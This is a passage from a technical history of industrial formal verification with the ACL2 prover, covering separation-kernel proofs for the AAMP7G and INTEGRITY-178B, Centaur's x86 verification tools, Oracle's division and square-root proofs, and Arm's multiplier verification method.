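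The induction again reduces to a single step. If every segment except those of B were erased, everything left would be black, so any segment of B, other than an outbox F is writing to, would be black after the next step. The erased segments are not allowed to affect that segment, so by the separation property it has the same content after a step from the real state, and is therefore black there too.

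Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004) report in *Formal Verification of AAMP7 Intrinsic Partitioning* that they revised the property many times during this exercise because they could not prove anything with their early versions. Koolen and Schmaltz later formalised the firewall in Isabelle/HOL in *Formal Methods for MILS*.

### From the policy to the microcode

The proof that the AAMP7G has the separation property uses two models of the processor. The partition schedule is a list in the abstract model, but in the low-level model it is a chain of records in memory, each containing the address of the next, as on the real chip. ACL2 checked that the abstract model satisfies the property and that the low-level model corresponds to the abstract one. In both models, one step is a partition's whole turn, in which the microcode loads the partition's saved state, the partition runs until something interrupts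 it, and the microcode saves the partition's state again.

The low-level model has about 3,000 lines and follows the microcode instruction by instruction. At address 0530, for example, the microcode copies the current partition's number into a register with `P=T`. The corresponding line of the model is `(st. Partition = Tx)`.

The model also treats memory as microcode programmers do, as a long row of numbered cells that one can only read or write. This made the proof much harder. In the abstract model, changing one record obviously leaves the others alone. In the low-level model, that holds only if the records do not overlap, so the prover needs rules such as

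```
if X and Y have no address in common,
then read(X, write(Y, values, memory)) = read(X, memory)
```

Each record has dozens of fields, the chain can have any length, and the prover has to establish the condition repeatedly. The team built a library to automate this reasoning. Getting ACL2 to find the proofs took more than 95% of the project's effort, although replaying them took only about four hours. Wilding (2006) says in *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* that the definitions and lemmas fill hundreds of pages.

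### The review and the certificate

The low-level model was written by hand, and no theorem connected it to the real microcode. *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification* (Greve, Richards and Wilding, 2004) describes the review that made this connection, held in March 2004 with a team from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The reviewers received cross-referenced listings of the microcode and the model, an explanation of both languages, and a small program that finds all "trusted" microcode, meaning microcode that runs with memory protection switched off.

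The reviewers went through every line of trusted microcode to check that the model left nothing out, added nothing, and described in each of its lines what the microcode does. They also examined the separation property and the functions in it. This review took most of the evaluation time. The reviewers did not need to follow the proof, because they could rerun it. According to Miller, the certifiers did so at their own site with a trusted copy of ACL2.

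Rockwell Collins accepted such a difficult proof because a more abstract model, though easier to reason about, would have required reviewers to judge whether each abstraction was justified. With the detailed model, the computer handled the difficult reasoning and the reviewers compared short pieces of text. They could still have made mistakes, and Miller concluded from the time it took that companies should translate designs into models automatically, as AMD did with its RTL.

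In May 2005 the NSA certified the AAMP7G to process data from unclassified to top secret at the same time. Miller describes the chip as certified to meet the requirements of EAL7, the highest of seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Rockwell Collins' *Turnstile A High Assurance Cross Domain Platform* (2007) more cautiously calls the requirements "similar to" EAL7. Miller thinks the verification was probably the most expensive of the company's trials, but also one of the most important, because several later products depended on the certificate.

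Rockwell Collins later modelled the chip's full instruction set in ACL2 to prove that individual programs inside a partition are correct. The model and its supporting files came to about 100,000 lines. The engineers checked the model by running the diagnostic programs they use to test real processors. The separation proof does not depend on this model, because no program in a partition can affect the partitioning.

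### A separation kernel in C

INTEGRITY-178B, an aircraft operating system from Green Hills Software, keeps partitions separate in software, as the AAMP7G does in microcode. Systems that use it had already passed the most demanding level of the aviation software standard DO-178B, but a Common Criteria evaluation at a high assurance level also required formal analysis. *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards, 2010) describes how Rockwell Collins did that analysis with ACL2.

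The original separation property did not fit, because it works only with a fixed schedule, and what happens in one step of INTEGRITY-178B can influence what runs next. The replacement, called GWVr2, uses a graph G that lists, for each element of the system's state, the elements that may influence its next value. The theorem is

```
system(s) = system*(G, s)
```

Here *system* is one step of the kernel. *System** computes the same step with a separate copy of the kernel for each element of the new state, and each copy receives only the elements that G lists. In the earlier example, the copy that computes *b* receives *b* but not *a*. It gets the same input whether the secret is 5 or 8, so it must give the same answer. The leaky step produces 4 in one case and 3 in the other, so the equation fails. The theorem would hold trivially for a graph that let everything influence everything, so someone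 must still check that the graph permits only acceptable flows.

The kernel is written in C, and reviewers again had to compare the code with a handwritten model. Richards's team defined ACL2 macros so that the model would look like the C code. For example, `Element->next = NULL` in C becomes `((Element -> next) @= (NULL))` in the model. ACL2 has no loops, so each loop becomes a recursive function, with a proof that it terminates. A pointer becomes a path through the data, much like a file path.

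The kernel must also handle unpredictable events, such as interrupts and requests from application programs. The model represents these with "oracles", functions about which the proof assumes almost nothing. One oracle determines how many requests arrive and another determines their types. Since the theorem holds whatever the oracles return, it covers every possible sequence of requests.

The team built the graph for the whole kernel from graphs for its individual functions, and proved two lemmas for each function. Richards illustrates them with a function that removes an element from a linked list. The first lemma is that if two states agree on every input the graph lists, then after the function runs they agree on everything it may change. The second is that the function changes nothing else. Without the second lemma, the proof would not rule out a function writing a secret to a place its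 graph didn't list.

### What the Common Criteria certificate covered

ACL2 did not check the whole kernel. The security policy and the description of the kernel's interfaces were formal, but the design documents were "semiformal" in Common Criteria terms. Here that meant a mathematical treatment with some proofs that no machine had checked. The proofs also left out the layer of C and assembly code that depends on the processor. The model includes only the properties required of that layer, and reviewers examined the code by hand. Leaving this layer out let Green Hills use the same formal evidence for several processors. Kleidermacher of Green Hills therefore seems to have overstated the analysis, though, in telling VITA Technologies that "every line of kernel code has been mathematically analyzed".

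Richards gives the result as EAL6+, meaning level 6 with some stricter requirements, and dates the certificate to September 1, 2008. But the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) states that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". It met High Robustness, a separate US government standard for separation kernels whose mix of requirements matches none of the seven levels.

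The proof was one of several kinds of evidence. The evaluators also ran all of Green Hills' automated tests, which were designed to exercise every instruction and branch in the code. An NSA team then tried to break into the system and concluded that it could resist a highly capable attacker. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the kernel's security record is due to the proof. Neither Richards nor the official report mentions any bug that the proof found.

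The certificate covered one version of the kernel on one circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. The sec-certs page *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* lists a 2009 update for a Joint Strike Fighter processor board and shows that the original certificate expired in July 2012.

### Timing channels and other gaps

Both separation theorems cover the contents of memory and registers but not how long an operation takes, so a program can still send information by changing the timing of events. Suppose that partition A can delay the start of B's turn by making a slow request to the kernel just before its own turn ends. If A does this only to send a 1, B can read the message with a clock, although A has written nothing that B can see. The Spectre attacks also rely on timing.

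The AAMP7G's strict time slices are meant to prevent one partition from taking another's time, but Greve and colleagues proved only the separation of memory. For INTEGRITY-178B, the evaluators assumed that if timing channels exist, the programs on the system are trustworthy enough not to exploit them. The kernel has settings that eliminate most covert channels and reduce the capacity of the rest, but they also reduce performance. The manual explains these settings only in outline. Customers who need a numerical limit on the leakage have to do further analysis, which Green Hills offers to help with under contract.

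The theorems also assume that the machine is already in a secure state, and in both projects the evidence that the system starts up correctly is outside the main proof. A separation kernel enforces whatever policy its configuration contains. If a system designer mistakenly gives an unclassified partition access to secret memory, the kernel will allow the access, and the theorem will still be true.

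## Centaur Technology's x86 processors

A small team at Centaur Technology, which designed x86 processors in Austin, Texas, used ACL2 from about 2007 to 2021. Its proofs had to keep working while engineers changed the design every day, whereas the AAMP7G's separation proof had to succeed only for the microcode version under review.

Centaur, a subsidiary of VIA, had just over 100 employees and did everything except manufacture the chips. Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung used its Nano processor. As a pilot project, the founders asked two verifiers to prove that the Nano's microcode for floating-point division was correct. The verifiers succeeded with ACL2, and Slobodová and colleagues report that the company then gave them a harder problem, verifying the circuit for floating-point addition. Hunt recalls that the team convinced Centaur by finding a bug that the company had been shipping for years,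 but he does not identify the bug. By 2011 the team had about four full-time positions. Commercial verification tools could cost more than $100,000 per user per year, whereas ACL2 was free and the team could write its own tools in it.

### Translating the whole design

The work starts with VL, an ACL2 program that reads the processor's Verilog. AMD's translator turned each signal into an ACL2 function. Centaur's first flow instead represented the circuit as data, as Brock and Hunt had done for the FM9001. A half adder, which adds two bits, is a module with two parts:

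```
half-adder: inputs a, b; outputs sum, carry
    sum   = xor(a, b)
    carry = and(a, b)
```

An interpreter written in ACL2 computes what a module does by evaluating its parts, down to gates whose behaviour is built in. Engineers can also search the data, write programs that analyse it, and translate it back into Verilog. The team ran Centaur's regression tests on the retranslated Verilog to see whether it passed and failed the same tests as the original.

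In Verilog, if any input bit of an addition is unknown, the whole result is unknown, although a real adder would still compute some bits correctly. VL adds gates to reproduce Verilog's behaviour.

The team built other tools on the same data, including one that looks for suspicious code without proving anything. It would flag the following line, in which `write3vld` appears twice and `write2vld` is missing:

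```
somevld = write3vld | write3vld | write1vld | write0vld
```

By 2021 Centaur's engineers had to run the analyser before they could submit a change. Another tool helped with late repairs to the Nano, which contained spare gates so that designers could fix a bug by changing only the wiring. The tool searched for a suitable fix and proved that the repaired circuit matched the corrected RTL.

The design more than doubled in size in these years, as figures from Slobodová and colleagues and from Hunt show:

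| Year | Lines of Verilog | Time to read them | When the proofs ran again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 600,000 | About 20 minutes | Most nightly, the largest multiplier proofs weekly |
| 2017 | 1.4 million | About 5 minutes | Nightly, on more than 100 machines |
| 2021 | 1.5 million | 9 minutes | After each design update, on 154 cores |

A proof could fail because the design had a bug, but also because the specification was wrong, a tool ran out of memory, or the designers had added a feature. Before reporting a bug, the team found the cause of the failure and confirmed the bug on Centaur's own simulator. According to Hunt, they never reported a false bug.

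### The media-unit adder

*Centaur Technology Media Unit Verification* (Hunt and Swords, 2009) describes the addition proof in detail. The circuit has 33,700 lines of Verilog in 680 modules, and its physical version has 432,322 transistors. It has 1,074 inputs, 26 of them clocks, and 374 outputs. In each clock cycle, it can accept four pairs of 32-bit numbers, two pairs of 64-bit numbers or one pair of 80-bit numbers, and it delivers the sums after two cycles.

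For each size of number, one theorem states that the circuit's result and flags equal those of a specification, for all operands and all settings of the status register. The specification consists of integer operations such as shifts and additions. A separate ACL2 proof showed that the specification implements the IEEE standard, and the team compared it with Intel and AMD processors on many millions of operand pairs.

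The proof uses symbolic simulation, which runs the interpreter on variables instead of zeros and ones. The half adder's carry is then the formula "a and b", while each output of the media unit is an enormous formula. Hunt and Swords simplify these formulas by setting the control inputs to the values that select a particular kind of addition. They then convert the formulas to BDDs, the decision diagrams introduced earlier, and compare them with the BDDs of the specification.

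Without further preparation, the BDDs would become too large. To add two numbers with different exponents, the circuit first shifts the significand of the smaller number to the right. If the exponents are equal, it adds bit 0 of one significand to bit 0 of the other. If they differ by 2, it adds bit 0 of the larger number's significand to bit 2 of the smaller number's. A BDD stays small only if the bits that the circuit adds together are close in its variable order, and no single order achieves this for every shift.

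Hunt and Swords therefore split the theorem into cases. Within most cases the difference between the exponents is constant, so they can choose a suitable order. They also separate true additions from subtractions, since adding a negative number is a subtraction. They group together differences too large for the shift to matter, and give special inputs such as infinities their own cases. This produces 138 cases for 32-bit numbers, 298 for 64-bit and 858 for 80-bit.

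Each simulation has to cover the inputs of its case and no others. Suppose a case contains every pair of bits except 00. The simulation can use *x* as the first bit and "*y* or not *x*" as the second. As *x* and *y* vary, these expressions produce only 01, 10 and 11. The team proved in ACL2 that its general procedure for constructing such expressions always covers exactly the intended inputs.

The circuit also computes several candidate results in parallel and then selects one. The variable order for a case may suit only the selected candidate, and the BDDs for the others can be huge. The conversion procedure therefore limits the size of each BDD. When one exceeds the limit, the procedure discards it and records only that its value could be false or true. This is often enough. For example, if a discarded BDD is one input of an AND gate and the other input is always false in this case, the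 output is false regardless. If an output does depend on a discarded BDD, the procedure starts again with a higher limit.

After the simulations, the cases still have to be joined. For 80-bit numbers *a* and *b*, the argument is:

```
for each i:  if case_i(a, b), then circuit(a, b) = spec(a, b)
coverage:    if legal(a, b), then case_1(a, b) or ... or case_858(a, b)
therefore:   if legal(a, b), then circuit(a, b) = spec(a, b)
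```

ACL2 checks the cases and also checks that together they cover every input. Other groups had split floating-point addition into cases in the same way, but they used unverified simulators, and one group relied on a separate argument that its cases covered every input.

The simulations took 9 minutes for 32-bit numbers, 36 for 64-bit numbers and 48 for 80-bit numbers. The whole process, including reading the Verilog, took about 75 minutes because parts of it ran in parallel. Choosing the cases required an understanding of floating-point addition but not of Centaur's circuit. In Russinoff's proof of the Athlon adder, by contrast, even a small change to the RTL could require new lemmas.

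Centaur had tested the adder thoroughly before the proof began, but the verifiers still found two flaws, both of which Centaur fixed. They noticed a timing error when they first looked at the unit. Symbolic simulation exposed the other flaw, which made the adder return twice the correct value for four of the 2^160 possible pairs of 80-bit operands. Slobodová and colleagues probably mean the same bug when they report one that affects exactly one pair. Their count ignores the order of the operands, which accounts for a factor of two, and it may also treat a pair and the same pair with both signs reversed as one.

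### GL, a verified bit-blaster

A mistake in a bit-blaster could make a false statement look like a theorem. Centaur's first general bit-blaster, called G, was a Lisp program outside ACL2's logic, so nobody could prove it correct in ACL2. Swords rewrote it inside the logic as GL, short for "G in the Logic", and proved it sound.

GL proves finite theorems, which one could in principle settle by trying every value. Davis and colleagues illustrate it with a theorem that two functions agree whenever *A* is an even 8-bit natural number and *B* is an odd 6-bit integer. The user chooses how many Boolean variables represent each number, here 9 for *A*, including a sign bit, and 6 for *B*. GL then proceeds as follows:

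1. It proves that the variables can represent every *A* and *B* that the theorem is about. With only five variables for *A*, the simulation would miss the larger numbers, and this check would fail.
2. It works out what the conditions imply for the individual bits. The lowest bit of *A* and its sign bit must be 0, and the lowest bit of *B* must be 1. This leaves 12 free variables.
3. It runs both functions on these variables and compares the results. They are either always equal, which proves the theorem, or GL returns values for which they differ.

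GL can also run out of memory and give no answer. When it succeeds, the result is an ordinary ACL2 theorem, so a user can combine it with others that need induction or rewriting. *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems* (Swords and Davis, 2011) explains that the only code a user has to trust besides ACL2 is an extension that stores identical data once and saves the results of function calls for reuse.

Reducing everything to bits is inefficient when a theorem also involves large structures. *Term-Level Reasoning in Support of Bit-blasting* (2017) describes an extension that lets GL also work with abstract expressions. FGL, the later version of GL, is a symbolic simulator that can also apply rewrite rules. Both versions are verified and public.

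Slobodova, Swords and colleagues (2021) write in *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors* that FGL, better SAT solvers and faster model-building let them prove theorems about larger parts of the design. Their proofs moved from a single adder or multiplier to the module that contains all the execution units. That module's inputs and outputs change less often than those of the units inside it, so fewer design changes break the proofs. The theorems also need fewer assumptions about what the surrounding circuits do.

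### Checking a SAT solver's answers

When BDDs grow too large, GL can call a SAT solver, a separate program usually written in C or C++. If the solver finds inputs for which the circuit and the specification differ, ACL2 can confirm the difference by running both on those inputs. If the solver reports that no such inputs exist, confirming the result requires further evidence.

Some solvers can supply a proof made of steps called resolutions. From "x or y" and "not x or z", resolution derives "y or z", because *x* is either false or true. Suppose a solver has to show that three conditions contradict each other:

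```
(1) x or y
(2) not x or y
(3) not y
```

Resolving (1) and (2) gives *y*, which contradicts (3). Real proofs may need an enormous number of these steps, and finding them takes a sophisticated search, but checking each step is simple. Centaur therefore used a checker written and verified in ACL2. The checker works with any solver that writes its proofs in the required format.

Moore and Heule report that a later checker, already in use at Centaur in 2017, adds only about 10% to the running time on large proofs. During development, the team usually switched checking off and marked the results with a trust tag. In 2011 the team also used a program called ABC to simplify formulas. ABC could not provide evidence for the checker, so theorems that depended on it were only as reliable as ABC.

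SAT solving made it much quicker to verify additional instructions. The Nano's packed-integer unit, which applies one operation to several numbers at once, supports about 120 operations. The team verified all but three within a couple of weeks. Rerunning the proofs took forty minutes, except for one instruction that took the SAT solver almost three hours.

In the project that Goel and colleagues described in 2019, the team proved that about 600 micro-operations execute correctly. About 10% of micro-operations, including division, square root and floating-point multiplication, still needed human help. Most operations finish in a fixed number of cycles, so GL can simulate them from start to finish. Some dividers take longer for some inputs, so the user must find an invariant and prove it by induction.

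### Microcode and its loops

Proofs about micro-operations do not show that the microcode programs built from them are correct. Microcode uses jumps between numbered locations and has no loop statements or data structures. Centaur kept changing its microcode even after the hardware design was frozen, because this was the preferred way to fix bugs.

In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords built an ACL2 model that follows these changes. The program that generated the contents of the chip's microcode memory also generated the model's copy. The team determined which micro-operations each entry stands for by symbolically simulating the RTL that translates it. For many micro-operations, the model uses specification functions that the team had proved equal to the execution units. Yu's model of the Motorola 68020 had no such link to the hardware. The model in *Microcode Verification*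 runs about 250,000 micro-operations per second, so engineers could also test microcode on it.

One of their examples fills an area of memory with zeros. Register *g0* holds 0, *adr* holds an address, and *g8* holds the number of 8-byte entries to clear:

```
loop:  memory[adr] = g0
       adr = adr + 8
       g8 = g8 − 1; if g8 = 0, return
       go to loop
```

The theorem is that if *adr* starts at *a* and *g8* starts at a positive number *n*, the routine clears *n* entries starting at *a* and leaves *adr* at *a* + 8*n* and *g8* at 0. For example, if *a* is 80 and *n* is 3, it clears the entries at 80, 88 and 96 and leaves *adr* at 104.

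The proof is by induction on *n*. The user first proves what a single pass does, once for the last pass and once for any other. If *n* = 1, the only pass clears the entry at *a*, adds 8 to *adr* and returns, as the theorem requires. If *n* is larger, the first pass clears the entry at *a* and leaves *a* + 8 in *adr* and *n* − 1 in *g8*. By the induction hypothesis, the remaining passes clear *n* − 1 entries starting at *a* + 8, and *adr* ends at

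```
(a + 8) + 8(n − 1) = a + 8n
```

The user supplies the loop's precondition, its effect and the value that decreases, and a macro generates the induction. GL can often prove the theorems about single passes through the loop without help. The user then treats the whole loop as one step in a larger program.

Real routines also leave intermediate values in many registers, and specifying each one would be tedious. The specification therefore takes the final machine state as an extra input and copies the irrelevant registers from it. Those registers then match automatically, so the theorem does not constrain their values.

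The team verified a 54-instruction routine that divides a 128-bit number by a 64-bit one, with a proof that used 11 such blocks. The routine that decompresses strings while the processor starts up was harder to verify. It has about 800 lines and several nested loops, and its proof used about 50 blocks. Centaur's engineers often changed the routine during the verification work, for example to add new kinds of compression.

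The model executes micro-operations one at a time, in order, whereas the real chip has many in progress at once and can finish them out of order. Reading register *g0* takes one line in the model, but the hardware has to select the current value of *g0* from several pending results. The microcode theorems assume that the hardware does this correctly.

### The x86 model and whole instructions

Proving that microcode implements an x86 instruction also requires a mathematical definition of the instruction. Goel wrote most of the ACL2 model of x86, with Hunt and Kaufmann. It has about 60,000 lines and covers 413 opcodes (the codes that identify instructions), including those that only operating systems may use. It also models paging, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones. Coglio and Goel's *Adding 32-bit Mode to the ACL2 Model of the x86 ISA* (2018) extended the model, which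 had covered only 64-bit programs, to 32-bit ones.

Writing such a model is difficult because no complete specification is public. Intel's and AMD's manuals exceed 4,000 pages, but Hunt says they are nowhere near enough to build a working processor, and that manufacturers keep thousands of further requirements private. Co-simulation against a physical processor can help. Centaur similarly compared its addition specification with Intel and AMD chips. In a 2016 dissertation, Goel calls the model "validated". The instruction proofs provide another check, because an error in the model would usually make a proof about a correct chip fail.

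Goel and colleagues work through SHRD, an instruction that shifts one register to the right and fills the gap with bits from another. On one Centaur design it takes 14 micro-operations, apart from those that only set flags. They do not perform the shift in the obvious way. In hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, a shift by 16 bits looks like this when the other register ends in 7788:

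| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Start with the register to be shifted | 0123 4567 89AB CDEF |
| Replace its last 16 bits with those of the other register | 0123 4567 89AB 7788 |
| Rotate the whole value right by 16 bits | 7788 0123 4567 89AB |

The specification shifts the first value right by 16 bits and fills the vacated bits with 7788, which gives the same result. The theorem for this variant covers all values of the two registers and of the byte that specifies the shift.

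The team simulated the RTL to obtain the 14 micro-operations and proved that the sequence has the effect that x86 requires. They did not write a separate specification of how the hardware chooses the micro-operations, because it would have been as complicated as the design and would have changed as often. If a designer used different internal registers, the proof usually still worked without changes.

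These proofs exposed bugs that proofs about single micro-operations could not have caught. Some micro-operations received an arbitrary input where they needed 0. One variant of a vector instruction ignored the mask that selects which elements to process. Other vector instructions failed to raise an error when they should have. By 2019, the team had completed whole-instruction proofs for only a small subset of the roughly 3,400 instruction variants.

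### Scale and bugs by 2021

Centaur's processor at the end of this period had eight cores and a unit for evaluating neural networks. Hunt reports that the team checked thousands of properties of the design, covering more than 1,000 instructions. Some individual proofs needed over 40 gigabytes of memory and more than 150 hours of processor time, so the team had to run many proofs in parallel to make rechecking practical.

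Hunt also says that the tools found thousands of bugs, many of which might otherwise have reached customers. This figure comes from a talk recommending the approach to other organisations, and it does not separate bugs exposed by proofs from simpler errors caught by the translator and its checks. The individual cases are better evidence, because the adder bug had survived thorough testing and the bug that led Centaur to invest had been in chips on sale for years.

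### What was proved about memory

Hunt calls the memory system the most complex part of a modern design. The team verified some of its invariants, including one about atomic updates, in which a core reads a value, changes it and writes it back without interference from other cores. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that holds 5. If both read the counter before either writes to it, both write 6 and one addition is lost. With atomic updates, the second core waits, and the counter reaches 7.

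Such invariants do not prove that memory works correctly. The instruction proofs use a simple model of memory, and no theorem connects this model to the circuits that load and store data. The proofs can therefore miss cache bugs, scheduler errors such as giving a micro-operation an old register value, and errors that arise only when several instructions interact. In May 2021 Slobodova and colleagues still listed out-of-order execution and the micro-operations that access memory as future work. Centaur thus had theorems about how individual instructions compute their results, but none that covered a whole processor running many instructions at once, as Sawada's did for the FM9801.

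### The move to Intel

Intel later hired some of Centaur's staff, including Swords, while Slobodova went to Arm. It is unclear whether anyone at Intel continued the proofs about Centaur's designs. The specifications of Centaur's micro-operations were proprietary, but VL, GL, FGL and the x86 model are in ACL2's public library, where other companies can use them.

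## Division at Oracle and multipliers at Arm

In the summer of 2013 Oracle was switching its SPARC server processors to a faster algorithm for division and square roots. According to Greg Grohoski, a vice-president for hardware development, in *Verifying Oracle's SPARC processors with ACL2* (2017), no test bench could cover all operand values, and Oracle lacked the expertise for a mathematical proof. The company's research laboratory contacted the University of Texas at Austin, and the project adopted ACL2. Oracle estimated that the proof would take two years, but the design was due to be frozen in less than one.

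According to Hunt, the division and square-root tests took more than a month on over 1,000 machines. Engineers had to weigh every design change carefully because of this delay, and bugs still appeared. With ACL2, a complete check took hours, so they could change the design daily.

### Dividing by repeated multiplication

Oracle used Goldschmidt's algorithm. To divide *A* by *B*, it multiplies both numbers by the same factors until the denominator is almost 1. This does not change the value of the fraction, so the numerator ends up close to A/B. The first factor is a rough value of 1/B from a table, and each later factor is 2 minus the current denominator:

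```
start:       T = table(B),   n = A·T,   d = B·T
each round:  r = 2 − d,      n' = n·r,  d' = d·r
```

For A = 1.2 and B = 1.6, the quotient is 0.75. If the table gives 0.6 for 1/B, the values are:

| | n | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the table lookup | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| After one round | 0.7488 | 0.9984 | 1.0016 |
| After two rounds | 0.74999808 | 0.99999744 | |

Each round squares the distance between *d* and 1, just as each step of the K5's formula squares the error of its reciprocal. The second multiplication in each step of the K5's formula needs the result of the first, but Goldschmidt's two multiplications don't depend on each other, so a pipelined multiplier can overlap them.

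The drawback of Goldschmidt's algorithm is that it never uses *A* or *B* again after the table lookup, so a rounding error in *n* carries through to the result. The K5's formula corrects small errors from earlier steps because it uses the original divisor in every step.

### Table size and the number of rounds

A 64-bit floating-point number has a 53-bit significand, and each round roughly doubles the number of correct bits. The accuracy of the table therefore determines how many rounds the hardware needs:

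| Correct bits from the table | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | |

If the table's estimate is accurate to 5 or 6 bits, the hardware needs four rounds to exceed 53 bits, but with 7 bits it needs only three. Each round adds clock cycles to every division. Each additional bit of accuracy in the table requires about twice as many entries, which take up more of the chip. The K5's 128 entries gave slightly more than 7 bits.

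These figures only illustrate the trade-off, since Oracle kept its real design secret. A slide in *A Brief Introduction to Oracle's Use of ACL2 in Verifying Floating-Point* (Rager, Ebergen and colleagues, 2015) labels its diagram of the algorithm "intentionally obfuscated".

The hardware needs somewhat more accuracy than the table above suggests, because it also rounds intermediate products. A designer who doesn't know exactly how much these rounding errors matter has to include a safety margin, such as a larger lookup table. A proof can show how much of that margin is necessary.

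### Bounding the error

Rager, Ebergen and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report*, assigned a variable to each source of error:

- The table's relative error is *u*, so that T = (1 − u)/B.
- Every multiplication except the last cuts its product from 2M bits to M, which loses less than 2^−M.
- The hardware computes 2 − d by inverting the bits of *d*, which is always off by 2^−M.

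They had to prove that these errors together stay within a fixed limit:

```
−max_error < approximation − A/B < max_error
```

If the table were the only source of error, the result after two rounds would differ from the true quotient by

```
n − A/B = −A·T·(u⁴ + u⁵ + u⁶ + ...)
```

In the example above, *u* is 0.04 and A·T is 0.72, so the formula gives −0.00000192, which is exactly 0.74999808 − 0.75. With the other errors included, the difference is a polynomial in many variables, which can be derived mechanically from the algorithm. The real algorithm also adds a small constant at the end.

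The team bounded this polynomial with interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers. If *u* lies between −1/128 and 1/128, for example, then u⁴ lies between 0 and 2^−28. Combining the intervals for all the variables gives an interval that contains the final error for every *A* and *B*. The team first did these calculations in a Java program and later verified them in ACL2.

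Even a tiny error can change a rounded result. If the exact quotient is 0.7549 and the approximation is 0.7551, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.76 instead of 0.75. The rest of the proof therefore had to show that the approximation, after the hardware's rounding step, gives the result that IEEE 754 requires.

### A smaller table and one round fewer

The error formula let the team try smaller tables and recalculate the bound. Rager and colleagues found that the division table could shrink by 50% and the square-root table by 75%. Grohoski reports a 60% reduction, presumably for both tables together. These figures are consistent if the division table was originally one and a half times the size of the square-root table.

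Hunt reports that the engineers then cut the table to 40% of its original size and made fixes so that the design still worked. They later enlarged it to 60% of the original size, which let them drop from four rounds to three. The new design was therefore smaller and faster than the original. Going from 40% to 60% adds less than one bit of accuracy, but that is enough if the table was just short of what three rounds require.

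By 2015 Oracle had reduced the delay of floating-point division, square root and integer division for a future processor core. Grohoski reports that the team proved each improvement correct before anyone implemented it, and that this made extensive round-the-clock testing unnecessary. The team also verified cryptographic instructions based on Montgomery's method, which multiplies large numbers modulo another number without dividing. The team cut the delay of one of these instructions by 25%. It is unclear how many of the later improvements reached a chip that Oracle sold.

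AMD's proofs had also led to hardware changes, but Oracle's engineers used the prover as a design tool. They could propose a circuit that used less hardware and find out the same day whether it would still be correct.

### Matching the algorithm to the Verilog

The error analysis concerns an algorithm made of multiplications and subtractions, while the Verilog describes adders, wires and gates. To connect them, Oracle used the Verilog tools that Centaur had written, as Hunt and colleagues note. Rager and colleagues divided the circuit into blocks and worked upwards in four steps:

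1. They wrote a specification for each small block, such as a group of adders, and verified it automatically with Centaur's bit-blaster GL.
2. They described in ACL2 how the blocks are wired together.
3. They used rewriting to prove what the connected blocks compute. One block, for example, reduces eight numbers to two, and the theorem is that sum + 2·carry = a + b + c + d + e + f + g + h.
4. They tried to prove that the wiring in the ACL2 description is the same as in the Verilog.

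In the last step, GL and the team's first circuit model could not handle the larger blocks. A newer model worked better, but in 2016 some problems were still too large. For those blocks, an error in the ACL2 description of the wiring could have gone unnoticed. Swords and Chau (2025) later presented end-to-end proofs in *Robust, End-to-end Correctness Proofs of Industrial Divide and Square Root RTL Designs*. Chau had worked on the Oracle project.

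The specification also had to be right. IEEE 754 is an 80-page document in English, and the team translated the parts it needed into ACL2 definitions, including infinities, very small numbers, error flags and four rounding modes. The team checked these definitions against eight million of Oracle's test cases.

To test the method, a designer planted three independent errors in the design. All three made the proofs fail in the expected places. The team reran the proofs every night on the current Verilog, which guarded against errors introduced late in the project.

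Accounts differ on whether the proofs found any real bugs. Hunt says they did, but Rager and colleagues, who did the work, concluded in 2015 that there were "No bugs in design". They may be describing different versions, because the design kept changing. Neither account describes a specific bug, so the smaller tables and shorter delays are the better-documented benefits.

Oracle had less success outside arithmetic. The team proved that certain instructions cannot be kept waiting forever, and verified a protocol that keeps the processors' caches consistent. But Rager and colleagues found that proofs about control logic, which need invariants, took too long for major products with deadlines.

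### Arm's two-step method

At Arm, engineers leave the comparison with the RTL to a commercial equivalence checker. Manjrekar (2025), in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*, describes the company's method for arithmetic hardware, which uses a model halfway between the RTL and the specification. Engineers write this model in RAC, a restricted subset of C++ with added data types for numbers of a chosen width. The proof then has two parts:

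```
RTL model  = RAC model        equivalence checker
RAC model  = specification    ACL2, after automatic translation
```

For the second part, a program translates the RAC model into ACL2 functions. The specification uses rational numbers, and the proofs rely on the library of rounding lemmas that Russinoff started at AMD.

*Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes earlier work in which Arm and Mentor compared floating-point units with reference models. Such a comparison shows that the hardware matches the reference, but both can contain the same error. The ACL2 proof removes this risk by relating the middle model to ordinary arithmetic. The result still depends on the equivalence checker and the translator being correct, because ACL2 checks neither.

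The difficult decision is how abstract to make the RAC model. For a multiplier, an engineer could write `a * b`. The ACL2 proof would then be trivial, but the equivalence checker would have to show that thousands of gates compute a product. Temel and Hunt (2021), in *Sound and Automated Verification of Real-World RTL Multipliers*, report that the usual automatic methods, BDDs and SAT solvers, fail on multipliers larger than about 12 by 12 bits. The engineer could instead copy the circuit's structure adder by adder. The checker would then find matching signals throughout the two descriptions and finish quickly, but someone would have to prove in ACL2 that this arrangement of adders multiplies.

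Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, avoid an intermediate C model. They argue that C models leave gaps between levels of abstraction and take effort to translate, so they compare the RTL directly with a reference design that is also RTL. They split the proof into lemmas for a model checker. The reference design, however, then has to be trusted or verified separately.

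Arm's programmers face a similar problem in software. In *Formally verifying a floating-point division routine with Gappa* (2025), Simon Tatham of Arm uses Gappa, a tool for bounding numerical errors, and the Rocq prover to analyse a division routine written in assembly language. After Gappa produced plausible bounds, a lot of work remained, including testing whether the formulas given to Gappa matched the machine code.

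### The structure of a multiplier

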